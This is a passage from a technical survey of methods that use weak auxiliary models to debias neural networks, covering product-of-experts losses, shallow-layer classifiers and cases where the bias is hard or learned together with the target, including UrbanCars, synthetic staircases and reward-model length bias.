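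So 86% of the sample fits one of two biases that researchers already knew about. This is good evidence that a small model can pick up known biases without anyone naming them, but weaker evidence that the model's errors are counterexamples in general, because the sorting used two categories from the literature. Sanh and colleagues mention only in passing that words such as "dull" and "boring" also seemed to trigger "contradiction". They don't report how common negation and five shared words are in MNLI as a whole, and long sentences can easily share five words. The sample also contains only extreme cases. If TinyBERT was right on about 67% of the training pairs too, it got about 130,000 wrong, and the sample covers less than 1% of those.

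### Product of experts for two classes

Sanh and colleagues used TinyBERT's outputs in a product of experts, which adds the two models' log-probabilities for each class. With two classes, each model needs only one output, the log odds of the positive class. Let $m$ be the main model's output and $w$ the auxiliary model's. The combined probability of the positive class is $\sigma(m + w)$, and the loss on a positive example is

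$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m + w) = \log\left(1 + e^{-(m+w)}\right)$$

The auxiliary model is already frozen at this stage, so $w$ is a constant and training changes only $m$. Gradient descent pushes $m$ upwards with force

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m} = 1 - \sigma(m + w)$$

For a main model that is still undecided, $m = 0$, and the force depends only on $w$:

| Auxiliary model on this example | $w$ | Its probability for the correct class | Force on $m$ |
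|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently right | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Confidently wrong | −3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

An example that the auxiliary model gets confidently wrong therefore has 20 times as much influence on the main model's training as one it gets confidently right. When the auxiliary model is undecided about an example, the main model trains on it exactly as it would with the ordinary loss.

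For an undecided main model, example reweighting gives a similar ratio. The two methods differ once $m$ moves away from zero, because reweighting multiplies the ordinary force by a fixed number, while the product of experts changes the value of $m$ at which the force fades. Suppose the main model already gets a counterexample right, with $m = 3$ and $w = -3$. Reweighting leaves a force of $0.95 \times 0.05 \approx 0.05$. The product of experts leaves a force of $1 - \sigma(0) = 0.5$, because the main model has only cancelled out the auxiliary model's mistake.

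The formula also shows what the main model ends up learning. If training could fit the data perfectly, the sum $m + w$ would equal the true log odds of the label given the input $x$, so

$$m^* = \log\frac{P(+ \mid x)}{P(- \mid x)} - w$$

The main model learns whatever the auxiliary model leaves unexplained. Where the auxiliary model already gives the right odds, $m^*$ is zero, so the main model gives even odds on its own. This removes the bias, but it would also remove anything else the auxiliary model has learned.

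### Gains on HANS and losses elsewhere

The next table gives averages over six runs. The two halves of HANS are the same size, so accuracy on the full set is the mean of the accuracies on each half. In the last row, the loss is the product-of-experts loss plus 0.3 times the ordinary loss.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, overlap right | HANS, overlap wrong | HANS, all | MNLI hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
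| BERT-base, standard training | 84.52% | 98.12% | 26.74% | 62.4% | 76.96% |
| TinyBERT, standard training | 66.93% | 99.80% | 0.44% | 50.1% | 46.65% |
| BERT-base, product of experts | 81.35% | 81.13% | 56.41% | 68.8% | 76.54% |
| BERT-base, both losses | 83.32% | 94.51% | 41.35% | 67.9% | 77.63% |

The main model's accuracy rose from 26.74% to 56.41% on the pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic. But it fell 17 points on the pairs that support the heuristic, so part of the gain came from answering "entailment" less often. Accuracy rose about 6 points over all of HANS and fell about 3 on MNLI. It also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 6 to 8 points on each half of HANS.

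The product of experts did not help on the hard MNLI pairs. This is surprising, because those pairs test whether a model relies on clues in the hypothesis alone, such as negation, and negation accounted for almost half of the confident errors in the hand-sorted sample. Adding the ordinary loss raised accuracy slightly above that of standard training.

Results on other tasks were mixed. In FEVER, a model judges whether evidence supports a claim. Accuracy rose from 55.13% to 59.95% on a special test set where the claim's wording alone does not reveal the answer, but fell from 85.61% to 81.97% on ordinary FEVER data. When Sanh and colleagues trained on SNLI, an older inference dataset, the product of experts raised accuracy on science questions from 69.71% to 74.13% but lowered it from 55.34% to 49.28% on a set of diagnostic sentences.

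On SQuAD, models answer questions by picking out words from a passage. Standard training did best on ordinary passages, with an F1 score of 88.68, compared with 86.49 with both losses and 83.11 with the product of experts alone. On passages with an added distracting sentence, standard training did worst, with 53.98, compared with 54.92 with the product of experts alone and 56.80 with both losses. Sanh and colleagues suggest that TinyBERT had learned more useful things on this task, so removing all of them did harm.

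They also tested a very strong artificial bias by adding a prefix to the hypotheses that usually revealed the label. The product of experts was less affected by this bias than standard training when the prefix was right at least 60% of the time. But as the prefix came close to being always right, the accuracy of the product of experts dropped too, because TinyBERT made hardly any errors for the main model to learn from.

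### How weak the auxiliary model has to be

Sanh and colleagues then replaced TinyBERT with larger versions of BERT, from 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters, and trained BERT-base against each of them. As the auxiliary model grew, BERT-base's accuracy on HANS increased up to a point, while its accuracy on MNLI fell slightly at first and then steeply.

With the largest auxiliary model, the main model answered "not entailment" to nearly every HANS pair. It therefore got 97% of the contradicting pairs right but only 3% of the supporting pairs, so its accuracy on all of HANS was 50%, the same as guessing. On MNLI it scored 28%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels.

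Sanh and colleagues attribute this to the number of examples on which the auxiliary model is confidently right. A larger model learns more of the intended task, for instance that "asleep" contradicts "awake". When it classifies such a pair correctly with $w = 3$, the force on the main model is 0.05, the same as if it had relied on a shortcut such as counting shared words, because the loss depends on the auxiliary model only through its output. With a strong auxiliary model, most pairs therefore contribute little, and the main model never learns much of what it needs for ordinary sentences.

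Weak gradients alone would leave the main model near chance, but the formula for $m^*$ suggests how it could fall below chance. Where the auxiliary model's odds are almost right, $m^*$ is close to zero, and small errors in those odds determine its sign. Suppose that for some type of pair the auxiliary model gives a label log odds of 3 (a probability of 95%), but the label is correct only 88% of the time (log odds of 2). The best output for the main model is then $2 - 3 = -1$. On its own, the main model therefore gives the label a probability of 27% and predicts against it, although the label is usually right. Sanh and colleagues report that larger auxiliary models were more confident, but they don't test whether those models were overconfident.

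A collapse this large is easy to notice because ordinary validation accuracy collapses too. Choosing between two moderately small models is harder, because the one that does better on HANS may do slightly worse on MNLI, and someone without a challenge set sees only the MNLI result.

### Training a small and a large model together

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, also began by freezing a trained small model and training a larger one against it. This always gave poor results, sometimes close to random guessing. They had chosen fairly strong small models, with up to half as many parameters as the larger one, to capture many kinds of bias. They write that these models had probably learned far more than the bias. That explanation is consistent with the collapse in the capacity experiment.

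Their solution is to train both models at once, so that the small one doesn't have to learn everything it is capable of learning. They minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\hat y_i^{\,e}, y_i) + 0.2\,\ell(\hat y_i^{\,l}, y_i)$$

where $\hat y^{\,l}$ is the low-capacity model's prediction and $\hat y^{\,e}$ is the prediction of the two models combined. A simple pattern, such as "grass is usually green", lowers both terms if the small model learns it, but only the first term if the large model does. Only the large model can express complex patterns well. After training, Clark and colleagues discard the small model.

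This arrangement encourages a division of labour but doesn't enforce it, since the large model can still learn the simple pattern as well. Clark and colleagues therefore want the two models to be conditionally independent, which means that once the label is known, the features of one model give no further information about those of the other. If $x_h$ and $x_l$ are the features of the high- and low-capacity models, independence and Bayes' rule give

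$$P(y \mid x_h, x_l) \;\propto\; \frac{P(y \mid x_h)\,P(y \mid x_l)}{P(y)}$$

The method requires the combined prediction to be a product of the models' separate estimates. For every batch, it fits the final layer of each model separately, so that each model outputs its own best estimate of the label, and then multiplies the estimates. If the models share a cue, the product counts it twice.

Take two equally common classes and a colour that is right 95% of the time. If one model uses the colour and the other is undecided, the combined probability is 0.95 and the average loss is about 0.20. If both use it, the combined probability is

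$$\frac{0.95^2}{0.95^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.997$$

The colour is still wrong 5% of the time, and the overconfident prediction incurs a very high loss in those cases, so the average loss rises to about 0.30. Training can reduce the loss by removing the colour from one of the models, and because of the extra term, the objective is lower if the small model keeps it.

The difference in capacity was essential. When Clark and colleagues used the same architecture for both models, the results were often worse than with no debiasing. The model meant to learn only simple patterns often did as well on ordinary data as the other model. Independence keeps the two models from learning the same thing, but it doesn't determine which one learns the bias.

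The table compares this method with standard training and with a version in which experts designed the biased model for the known bias. VQA-CP contains questions about pictures, and the most common answer to each type of question differs between training and test data. The animal pictures in the last row have backgrounds that mislead a classifier trained on small patches of the image.

| Test set | Standard training | Clark and colleagues | Bias known in advance |
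|---|---|---|---|
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 67.76% | 81.21% | 84.59% |
| VQA-CP | 57.65% | 68.44% | 70.32% |
| MNLI hard | 75.62% | 77.58% | 79.78% |
| HANS | 61.04% | 64.43% | 67.92% |
| Animals on misleading backgrounds | 78.42% | 80.01% | 87.71% |

Ordinary accuracy fell by only one point on MNLI and three points on the picture questions. The independence constraint greatly improved accuracy on the picture questions, which was 59.10% without it. It made almost no difference on HANS (64.25% without it) and slightly reduced accuracy on the animals (80.97% without it). Clark and colleagues attribute the last result to the network's almost perfect training accuracy, which left no well-defined best final layer to fit.

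The picture questions also show that the small model can learn much legitimate knowledge. For example, a model can learn that a question beginning "How many" calls for a number without looking at the picture. If the small model learns this, the large one may not. Clark and colleagues therefore use the small model to rule out answers to which it gives a very low probability, and the large model to choose among the rest. This raised accuracy from 66.10% to 68.44%. Without the independence constraint, it raised accuracy from 37.32% to 59.10%, which shows that much of this knowledge was in that version's small model and missing from its large one.

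### A classifier on the third layer of BERT

BERT-base has twelve layers, and earlier studies had found that the lower ones mainly encode words and syntax. A classifier on a lower layer might therefore be able to replace a small model. Clark and colleagues tried this with layers 3 and 6 and got no improvement. They suggested that even BERT's lower layers may be able to represent a great deal. They also tested image classification with an 18-layer ResNet, where a classifier after the first block of layers worked, one after the second worked slightly less well, and one after the third did not work.

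Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, did get a classifier on layer 3 to work. It learns an attention weight $a_i$ for each word or part of a word, and bases its prediction on the weighted average of their vectors at that layer. The attention weights show which words it relies on. During training, the method adds random noise $z_i$ to those words in particular before passing them to the upper layers:

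$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + a_i z_i$$

The shallow classifier and the main model train at the same time, and each sets the other's example weights. If $p_b$ and $p_m$ are the probabilities they give to the correct label, then

$$w_{\text{main}} = \begin{cases} 1 - p_b & \text{if } p_b > 0.8 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad w_{\text{shallow}} = \begin{cases} p_m & \text{if } p_m < 0.5 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

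An example that the shallow classifier gets right with 95% confidence has a weight of 0.05 in the main model's loss, while one it gets right with 75% confidence keeps its full weight. If the main model gives an example's correct label a probability of only 20%, that example has a weight of 0.2 in the shallow classifier's loss. The shallow classifier therefore learns mostly from examples that the main model already predicts well. Its loss updates only its own half a million parameters, not BERT's layers.

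With settings tuned on the challenge sets, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 71.2% on HANS and fell from 84.5% to 83.2% on MNLI. Most of the gain depended on the main model's example weights. HANS accuracy was 62.8% without them, so the noise by itself added little. It was 68.6% with both sets of weights but no noise.

Removing the shallow classifier's example weights also lowered accuracy, to 64.6% on HANS and 81.5% on MNLI, the lowest MNLI accuracy of any version. Ghaddar and colleagues found that the shallow classifier had become too accurate. On FEVER, its training accuracy rose from 70.8% to 85.7%, and the share of examples it got confidently right rose from 16% to 28%. These examples then had little influence on the main model's training.

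In one MNLI pair, a man's knees were bothering him in one sentence, and he was in tip-top condition in the other. Neither sentence contains a negation word, and they share almost no words, so recognising the contradiction takes some understanding of meaning. The classifier on layer 3 gave the correct label a probability of 0.77 without example weights and about zero with them. A classifier on a shallow layer can thus do more of the intended task than premise 3 allows, and designers have to prevent it from doing so. This may also be why Clark and colleagues did not succeed at the same depth.

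### A residual connection from layer 4

Premise 3 would be safer if the lower layers held the bias but little of the target. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this on the Quora question pairs in *A Simple yet Effective Self-Debiasing Framework for Transformer Models*. They attached a classifier to every layer of BERT and compared its accuracy on two kinds of pair. Biased pairs were duplicates with more than 70% of their words in common, or non-duplicates with less than 30%. Anti-biased pairs were the reverse.

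On biased pairs, the classifiers on layers 1 to 5 did almost as well as those on higher layers. On anti-biased pairs, all the classifiers did worse, and the lower ones did much worse than the higher ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that low and high layers both encode the bias, and that low layers encode fewer unbiased features. The evidence supports the claim that low layers encode fewer unbiased features, but it doesn't show that they encode none. The experiment covers only one bias, which the researchers knew beforehand.

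Their method puts one classifier on layer 4 and trains it in the ordinary way. During training, the top classifier receives the sum of the layer-4 and layer-12 representations. Because that classifier is linear, its output splits into two parts:

$$W(h_4 + h_{12}) + b = W h_4 + W h_{12} + b$$

This is close to a product of experts, since the contributions of the two layers add up before the softmax. But layer 4 contributes through the top classifier's weights $W$, which keep adapting, rather than through the finished predictions of a separate model. Wang and colleagues block the gradient along the added connection so that the top classifier's loss can't change layer 4 through it. They remove the connection after training, so the final model uses $h_{12}$ alone.

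They also tried an ordinary product of experts with the layer-4 classifier's probabilities. All the figures below are accuracies.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.5% | 62.3% | 91.0% | 33.5% |
| Ghaddar and colleagues, layer 3 | 83.2% | 71.2% | 90.2% | 46.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, product of experts | 83.6% | 62.6% | 79.7% | 59.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, residual connection | 82.8% | 72.6% | 88.4% | 59.8% |

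The residual connection did best on both challenge sets but lost somewhat more accuracy on ordinary data than Ghaddar and colleagues' method. The product of experts lost 11 points on ordinary Quora pairs, which suggests that layer 4 had learned much of the real task. It gained almost nothing on HANS, whereas Sanh and colleagues gained 6 points with TinyBERT. A shallow layer of a large model is therefore not interchangeable with a small model, even when the main model trains with the same type of loss.

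The choice of layer mattered less than the explanation implies. Wang and colleagues tried the classifier at each layer from 1 to 7, and the method worked well on all the challenge sets, with slightly worse results for the lowest two layers. If the method depended on a layer that holds the bias and little else, placing the classifier more than halfway up the network should have clearly worsened the results.

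They acknowledge that the top layer also discards some useful features in layer 4. To recover those features, they mixed the layer-4 representation back in at test time. Accuracy on the MNLI validation set improved slightly, but accuracy on anti-biased examples dropped considerably as the share of layer 4 increased. Layer 4 contained both the useful features and the bias, and a weighted average could not separate them.

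### Erasing features from the lower layers of image networks

*Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023) takes a more direct approach to image networks, attaching an auxiliary network to an intermediate layer and alternating between two steps. In the first, the auxiliary network learns to predict the label from that layer's output, without influencing the layers below. In the second, the auxiliary network stays fixed while the lower layers are trained to push its predictions towards equal probability for every class. This forces the lower layers to erase the features that the auxiliary network was using.

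The feature sieve does not use the auxiliary model's errors, so it does not need premise 4 and can work without counterexamples. BAR, the dataset of actions in their usual settings, has no counterexamples in its training set. When Tiwari and Shenoy tuned the method using only images from that training set, its average accuracy was 65.75%, compared with 35.32% for standard training and 48.15% for LfF. On CelebA, its accuracy on the conflicting groups was 88.04%, compared with 81.24% for LfF.

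Tiwari and Shenoy also measured what a linear classifier could read from each layer. They used images that joined a digit and a vehicle, like those of Shah and colleagues. After standard training, the vehicle's class, which was the harder cue, was partly readable in the earlier layers and less readable in the later ones. The upper layers thus suppressed a cue that was already present lower in the network. This doesn't fit a simple picture in which easy cues occupy the lower layers and hard cues appear only higher up.

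Erasing the easy cue did not always make the network learn the hard one. On the two-class Colored MNIST data, accuracy with random colours rose from 56.96% to 99.54%. On the joined images, accuracy fell to chance when the photographs were random, which shows that the network had stopped using the digit. But accuracy with random digits rose only from 58.14% to 62.37%, so the network had learned little about cars and trucks.

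The validation set determines where to attach the auxiliary network and how strongly to erase features. Tiwari and Shenoy could make the same method suppress either the simple cue or the complex one by changing which cue was reliable in that set. They warn that a simple feature may be the best and least biased predictor, and that the simple features, the spurious ones, those learned early in training and those found in early layers are not always the same.

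### Larger language models

BERT is now a weak baseline. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, trained three commercial language models on 10,000 pairs from SNLI, and the models averaged between 59% and 66% on a group of difficult inference test sets. DeBERTa-large, a successor to BERT trained on the full dataset, averaged 48.42%. However, training on SNLI lowered the larger models' scores on the difficult sets. GPT-4o-mini fell from 64.75% to 59.62% on these sets while improving from 85.02% to 92.47% on SNLI, and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 76.85% to 65.90%.

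The companies that sell these models don't let customers change the loss, so noise, residual connections and a product of experts are ruled out. Stacey and colleagues could only change the training data. Partly inspired by *Just Train Twice*, they replaced random training pairs with new pairs that the trained GPT-4o-mini misclassified. Average accuracy on the difficult sets was 59.39%, no better than the original 59.62%. The experiment doesn't test the idea of limited capacity, because the model that made the errors was as large as the final one and had finished training. At 92.5% accuracy, it would get only about 750 of 10,000 new pairs wrong, and some of those may be mislabeled.

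A direct test would train a large language model against a much smaller one without specifying the bias in advance. In April 2025, *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* stated that no training-based methods of automatic debiasing existed for large language models, and compared its own method with one that requires prior knowledge of the bias. Recent work on auxiliary models often relies on such knowledge too. The auxiliary model in *DBR* (2025) has a single layer and receives only a few words of each text, chosen to favour shortcuts. Limiting the input as well as the capacity makes it more biased than earlier auxiliary models.

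Auxiliary models are also used to debias reward models, which score a language model's answers according to human preferences and tend to favour long ones. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) cites 2023 work that used a product of experts to separate what people wanted from answer length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) alternates between training a reward model and training a second model that predicts reward from length, and penalises correlation between their outputs. In both cases the designers knew that length was the bias, so neither method relies on a small model to discover it.

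Newer work still makes the assumption about shallow layers, sometimes as part of the definition of a shortcut. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the term "shortcut" to imply that a model reaches its decision "at earlier layers". But a model can also reach a sound decision early. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that intermediate layers can be especially informative and that predictions can settle well before the final layers. A classifier a third of the way up a large language model might therefore have access to much of the information needed for the intended task, as the one on BERT's third layer did.

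## When the bias is not the easier cue, or is not learned alone

All the auxiliary models described so far depend on a bias that is easier to learn than the target and that a network learns for a while before it starts learning the target. Colour on Colored MNIST meets both conditions by a wide margin. To test smaller margins, researchers need data in which they can adjust the difficulty of each cue separately, which is hard with photographs or sentences.

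### Data with adjustable difficulty

Qiu and colleagues generate each example as a string of inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is a function $f_c$ of one block of $c$ inputs, and the bias attribute is a function $f_s$ of a separate block of $s$ inputs. The remaining inputs are irrelevant. A share $\lambda$ of the examples comes from strings on which the two functions agree, and the rest come from strings on which they disagree.

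In each experiment, the two functions are either both parities or both staircases. Adding inputs to a block makes its function harder to learn without changing the other. The main experiments use a small network with 100 hidden units and a constant supply of new examples. Qiu and colleagues test it on strings where the bias and the label are uncorrelated, and score from −1 to 1 how closely its predictions follow each cue. A target score of 0 means 50% accuracy, and 1 means 100%.

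When the bias is a 4-input parity, the target is a 10-input parity and the two agree 90% of the time, the network follows the bias fully before it learns the target. With staircases of 7 and 14 inputs, it learns both cues during the same period.

For parities, Qiu and colleagues also derive how strongly training pushes on each block at the first step. With suitable starting weights, the push on a bias input relative to the push on a target input is

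$$(2\lambda - 1)\,\frac{|\xi_{s-1} - \xi_{s+1}|}{|\xi_{c-1} - \xi_{c+1}|}$$

Here $\xi_k$ measures how closely a majority vote over all the inputs matches the product of $k$ of them. The majority vote is relevant because a hidden unit with equal weights switches on when most of its inputs are $+1$.

With 21 inputs, a target that depends on 10 of them, and a bias that agrees with the label in 90% of examples, the ratio is about 16 if the bias depends on 4 inputs, 1.3 if it depends on 8 and 0.8 if it depends on 10. A bias as complex as the target therefore starts slightly behind it, because the bias is less reliable. A bias with 8 inputs starts ahead only if it agrees with the label in more than about 82% of examples.

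### How much a learned bias slows the target

Once a network has learned the bias, the remaining gradient for the target depends on $\lambda$ alone. Suppose the network follows the bias with the confidence that minimises its loss, giving the label suggested by the bias a probability of $\lambda$. Each aligned example then pushes with force $1-\lambda$, and these make up a share $\lambda$ of the data. Each conflicting example pushes with force $\lambda$, and these make up a share $1-\lambda$. The total push towards the target is $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$. If the bias and the label were uncorrelated, the push would be $\tfrac12$, so the bias multiplies the target's gradient by

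$$4\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

At 90% agreement the target has 36% of its normal gradient, and at 99% it has about 4%. An easier bias reaches this point sooner, so it slows learning of the target for longer, as it did in the experiments.

The hidden units also specialise. Some keep their weight on the bias inputs, while others gradually learn the target. Qiu and colleagues found a similar division in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. When they refitted its last layer, 135 units had substantial weights for predicting the bird and 72 for predicting the background, with only 6 units in both sets. At high levels of agreement, the bias units stayed active even after the network had learned the target. A network can thus represent the two cues in largely separate units while its predictions depend on both, and an auxiliary model is useful only through its predictions.

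### A bias about as hard as the target

To test debiasing methods harder, Qiu and colleagues made two datasets in which the bias is closer to the target in difficulty. In the first, the bias is a 10-input staircase and the target is a 14-input staircase. They agree 90% of the time, and the dataset is a fixed set of 60,000 examples. In the second, each example joins two photographs. The target is whether one shows a cat or a dog, and the bias is whether the other shows a truck or an automobile. These agree 95% of the time.

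The staircases show why an auxiliary model has trouble here. A network first learns a staircase's opening term, which is a single input. The opening inputs of the bias and the target each agree with the label about 60% of the time, so the network starts learning both at once. Even a network that had learned only the bias's opening input would detect the bias poorly, since that input matches the full bias function only about 62% of the time. Premise 2, that training picks up the easier cue first, fails because the network learns the cues together. Premise 3 also fails, because at no point has the network learned the bias and little else.

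To measure the failure, Qiu and colleagues compared the examples that a method selects, $A$, with the true counterexamples, $B$, using the Jaccard score:

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A perfect selection scores 1. If there are 100 counterexamples, a method scores 0.5 if it selects 50 of them and nothing else, or if it selects all 100 plus 100 aligned examples.

JTT, which uses an early network's errors, and SPARE, which clusters that network's outputs, both identified the counterexamples well when the bias was an easy parity. On the two harder datasets, neither reached a score of 0.5 at any stopping point, so better tuning of the stopping time would not have made them work. Even with the best selection from any stage of training, the second network's worst-group accuracy was 42% on the staircases and 53% on the photographs.

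The table converts the target scores of the final models to accuracy on data without the correlation.

| Training | Hard staircases | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, on data without the correlation | 88% | 85% |
| Standard, on biased data | 78% | 69% |
| Debiasing methods, on biased data | 35% to 64% | 39% to 58% |
| Last layer refitted on balanced data | 81% | 78% |

Every debiasing method did worse than leaving the biased model alone. Refitting the last layer helped, but that requires data in which someone has already balanced the groups.

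SPARE's failure doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues' proof, because the proof treats each cue as a fixed feature that a network can learn all at once, whereas a staircase is a series of terms that the network learns one after another.

### A bias harder than the target

If the target is easier to learn than the bias, an auxiliary model learns the target first, and premise 1 is false. The auxiliary model's errors are then mostly bias-aligned examples, so emphasising them pushes the main model towards the bias. Frequent updates to JTT's error set would have the same effect in the digit example.

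This matters only if a harder bias does damage in the first place. It can do so when the network does not recognise the target with full confidence. Qiu and colleagues write the loss of a network that uses both cues as

$$L = -\lambda \log \sigma(\gamma_c + \gamma_s) - (1-\lambda)\log \sigma(\gamma_c - \gamma_s)$$

where $\gamma_c$ and $\gamma_s$ are the contributions of the target and the bias to the output. For any finite $\gamma_c$, the value of $\gamma_s$ that minimises the loss is above zero, so the network gains by using the bias as well.

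At 90% agreement, if $\gamma_c = 2$ (88% confidence from the target alone), the best $\gamma_s$ is about 1.3, and the network still gets counterexamples right, giving the correct label a probability of 67%. If $\gamma_c = 0.5$ (62% confidence), the best $\gamma_s$ is about 1.8, and the network gets counterexamples wrong. The switch happens when confidence from the target alone is about 80%. The calculation doesn't depend on which cue the network learned first, so a bias learned late can still mislead it when the target is faint.

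Question answering provides some evidence that biases that are harder to learn persist. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) ranks several shortcuts by how easily models learn them. Models that pick an answer out of a passage tended to rely on the answer's position over other shortcuts, while multiple-choice models tended to rely on words that correlate with the correct option. A small share of counterexamples in the training data stopped models from using the easiest shortcuts. Harder shortcuts, such as matching words from the question or looking for a phrase of the expected type, needed a larger share, and changing the share alone did not prevent models from using them. These shortcuts are harder to learn than the others, but not necessarily harder than understanding the passage.

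A model can also rely on a bias because it is more compact than the target. Suppose the label depends on the sum of two features, and a shortcut variable is almost equal to that sum. The model can use the shortcut with a single weight of 1, or the two features with a weight of 1 each. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights (L1) is 1 for the shortcut and 2 for the features, so it favours the shortcut. A penalty on squared weights (L2) is lowest when the shortcut has a weight of $\tfrac23$ and each feature has a weight of $\tfrac13$.

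*Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) found this pattern in synthetic data where the shortcut correlated with features that nobody had identified in advance. L1 gave all the weight to the shortcut, and L2 divided it between the shortcut and the features. Such penalties worked only when the shortcut correlated solely with known features. Adding a penalty to simplify an auxiliary model may therefore change which cue counts as simple.

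### Two biases of unequal difficulty

Real data often contain several biases, and a network may learn them at different times. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to study this. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Urban cars usually appear on an urban background, such as an alley, beside an urban object, such as a fire hydrant, while country cars usually appear with rural ones, such as a forest road and a cow.

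The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the 8,000 training images, independently of each other. Both match in 7,220 images, only the object matches in 380, only the background matches in another 380, and neither matches in 20.

After one pass over the data, a network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of balanced validation images, the object in 60.6% and the car in about 55%. After two passes, they matched the background and the object in about 71% each, and the car in about 63%. An auxiliary model stopped after one pass has therefore mainly learned the background, which appears to support premises 1 to 3.

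Upweighting that model's errors removes the background shortcut but leaves the object shortcut in place. A rule that uses only the background is wrong on 400 images, 380 of which have the usual object. Repeating each of the 400 images 19 times gives them the same total weight as the other 7,600, which makes the background useless for predicting the label. But the object still matches the car in 95% of the reweighted data, so it becomes the best shortcut available to the main model. Premise 5, that emphasising the errors yields the intended rule, therefore fails even if the auxiliary model captures the background perfectly.

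Li and colleagues measured how many percentage points accuracy falls when one or both cues are unusual. EIIL also gets its information about the bias from a briefly trained network.

| Method | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| LfF | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| EIIL, one pass | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL, two passes | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
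| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both sets of labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

EIIL shows the same reversal between one pass and two as JTT did. Poor detection isn't the cause, because Group DRO used the true labels for one bias and its model still came to rely more on the other. Worst-group accuracy doesn't reveal this exchange because it measures only the images where both cues are unusual, and accuracy on those images improved in every row.

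SPARE reduced dependence on both cues in Yang and colleagues' experiments, so the exchange is not inevitable. Li and colleagues' own method reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. It trains a separate last layer for each type of altered image and combines them, so someone has to know which types of bias to alter.

They found similar trade-offs on ImageNet. Many pictures of cartons in its training set carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and networks learn to associate the watermark with cartons. LfF, JTT and EIIL each increased reliance on at least one of three cues: watermark, texture or background. The increases for LfF and JTT were small. A watermark reduced overall accuracy by 25.4 points with standard training, 26.2 with LfF and 26.4 with JTT. Every method in these experiments retrained only the last layer, which limited how much it could change the network.

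### A target with an easy part

The target may also have features that are easy to learn. An auxiliary model then learns them along with the bias, which breaks premise 3, and the main model may lose information it needs.

Du (2023, *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*) joined handwritten digits to photographs of automobiles, trucks, cats and dogs. The photograph alone determined the label. In training, the digit 1 appeared only with automobiles and cats, and another digit only with trucks and dogs. A network could either ignore the digits or use them to narrow the four labels to two.

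The network used the digits. On test images that combined digits and photographs freely, it labelled 99.73% of the images with a 1 as "automobile" or "cat", and 99% of the dogs in this group as cats. Overall accuracy was 49.24%, compared with 87.75% for a network trained on the photographs alone. But it told vehicles from animals correctly 96.83% of the time. The network used the photograph for this easy distinction and the digit for the harder ones. Du compares this to a decision tree that uses simple features before complex ones. Retraining the last layer on data without the correlation raised accuracy only to 68.12%, so the network had probably lost some of the detail that separates cats from dogs.

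This training set has no counterexamples, but suppose 100 of 10,000 images broke the pattern. An auxiliary model that used only the digit would have to guess between two labels, so it would misclassify about half of the 9,900 aligned images. Its error set would contain those roughly 4,950 images and the 100 counterexamples. To produce a useful error set, the auxiliary model would also have to distinguish vehicles from animals, which is part of the target.

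The main model then loses different information depending on how the method uses the auxiliary model. In a product of experts, the main model gets little training signal for distinguishing vehicles from animals, because the auxiliary model already makes that distinction. Reweighting preserves the distinction, because a cat that the auxiliary model mistakes for a dog is still classified as an animal. But reweighting can discard a legitimate cue that is usually, but not always, right. If a cue is right on 80% of examples, giving the other 20% four times the weight makes it uninformative.

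Negation is one of the standard bias attributes in MNLI, but Qiu and colleagues point out that removing a negative word can change what a sentence means. Suppose a negation correctly gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of "contradiction", and the rest of the sentence gives odds of 1 to 2. Together the odds are 2 to 1 in favour. If the auxiliary model has learned the evidence from the negation, a main model trained by a product of experts keeps only the odds of 1 to 2 and gives the wrong answer.

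The length of a chatbot's answer raises the same difficulty for reward models. An answer may be longer because it is padded or because it is more complete. Removing the effect of length entirely is right if raters prefer longer answers because of the padding, but it discards useful information if they prefer them because they are more complete. The methods described earlier limit the auxiliary model to length, which stops it from learning other qualities, such as accuracy, but doesn't separate completeness from padding. A small model that received the full answers could learn those other qualities too, so even more of the target could be treated as bias.

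One can't tell from the training data alone which easy cues are legitimate. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites a result that two causal explanations can fit the same training distribution but differ on which feature will remain reliable. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a correlated feature may be useful, and that designers may then want a model to learn both cues. But a method that treats whichever cue the model learns first as the bias can't distinguish a legitimate easy cue from a bias.

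### What pretraining changes

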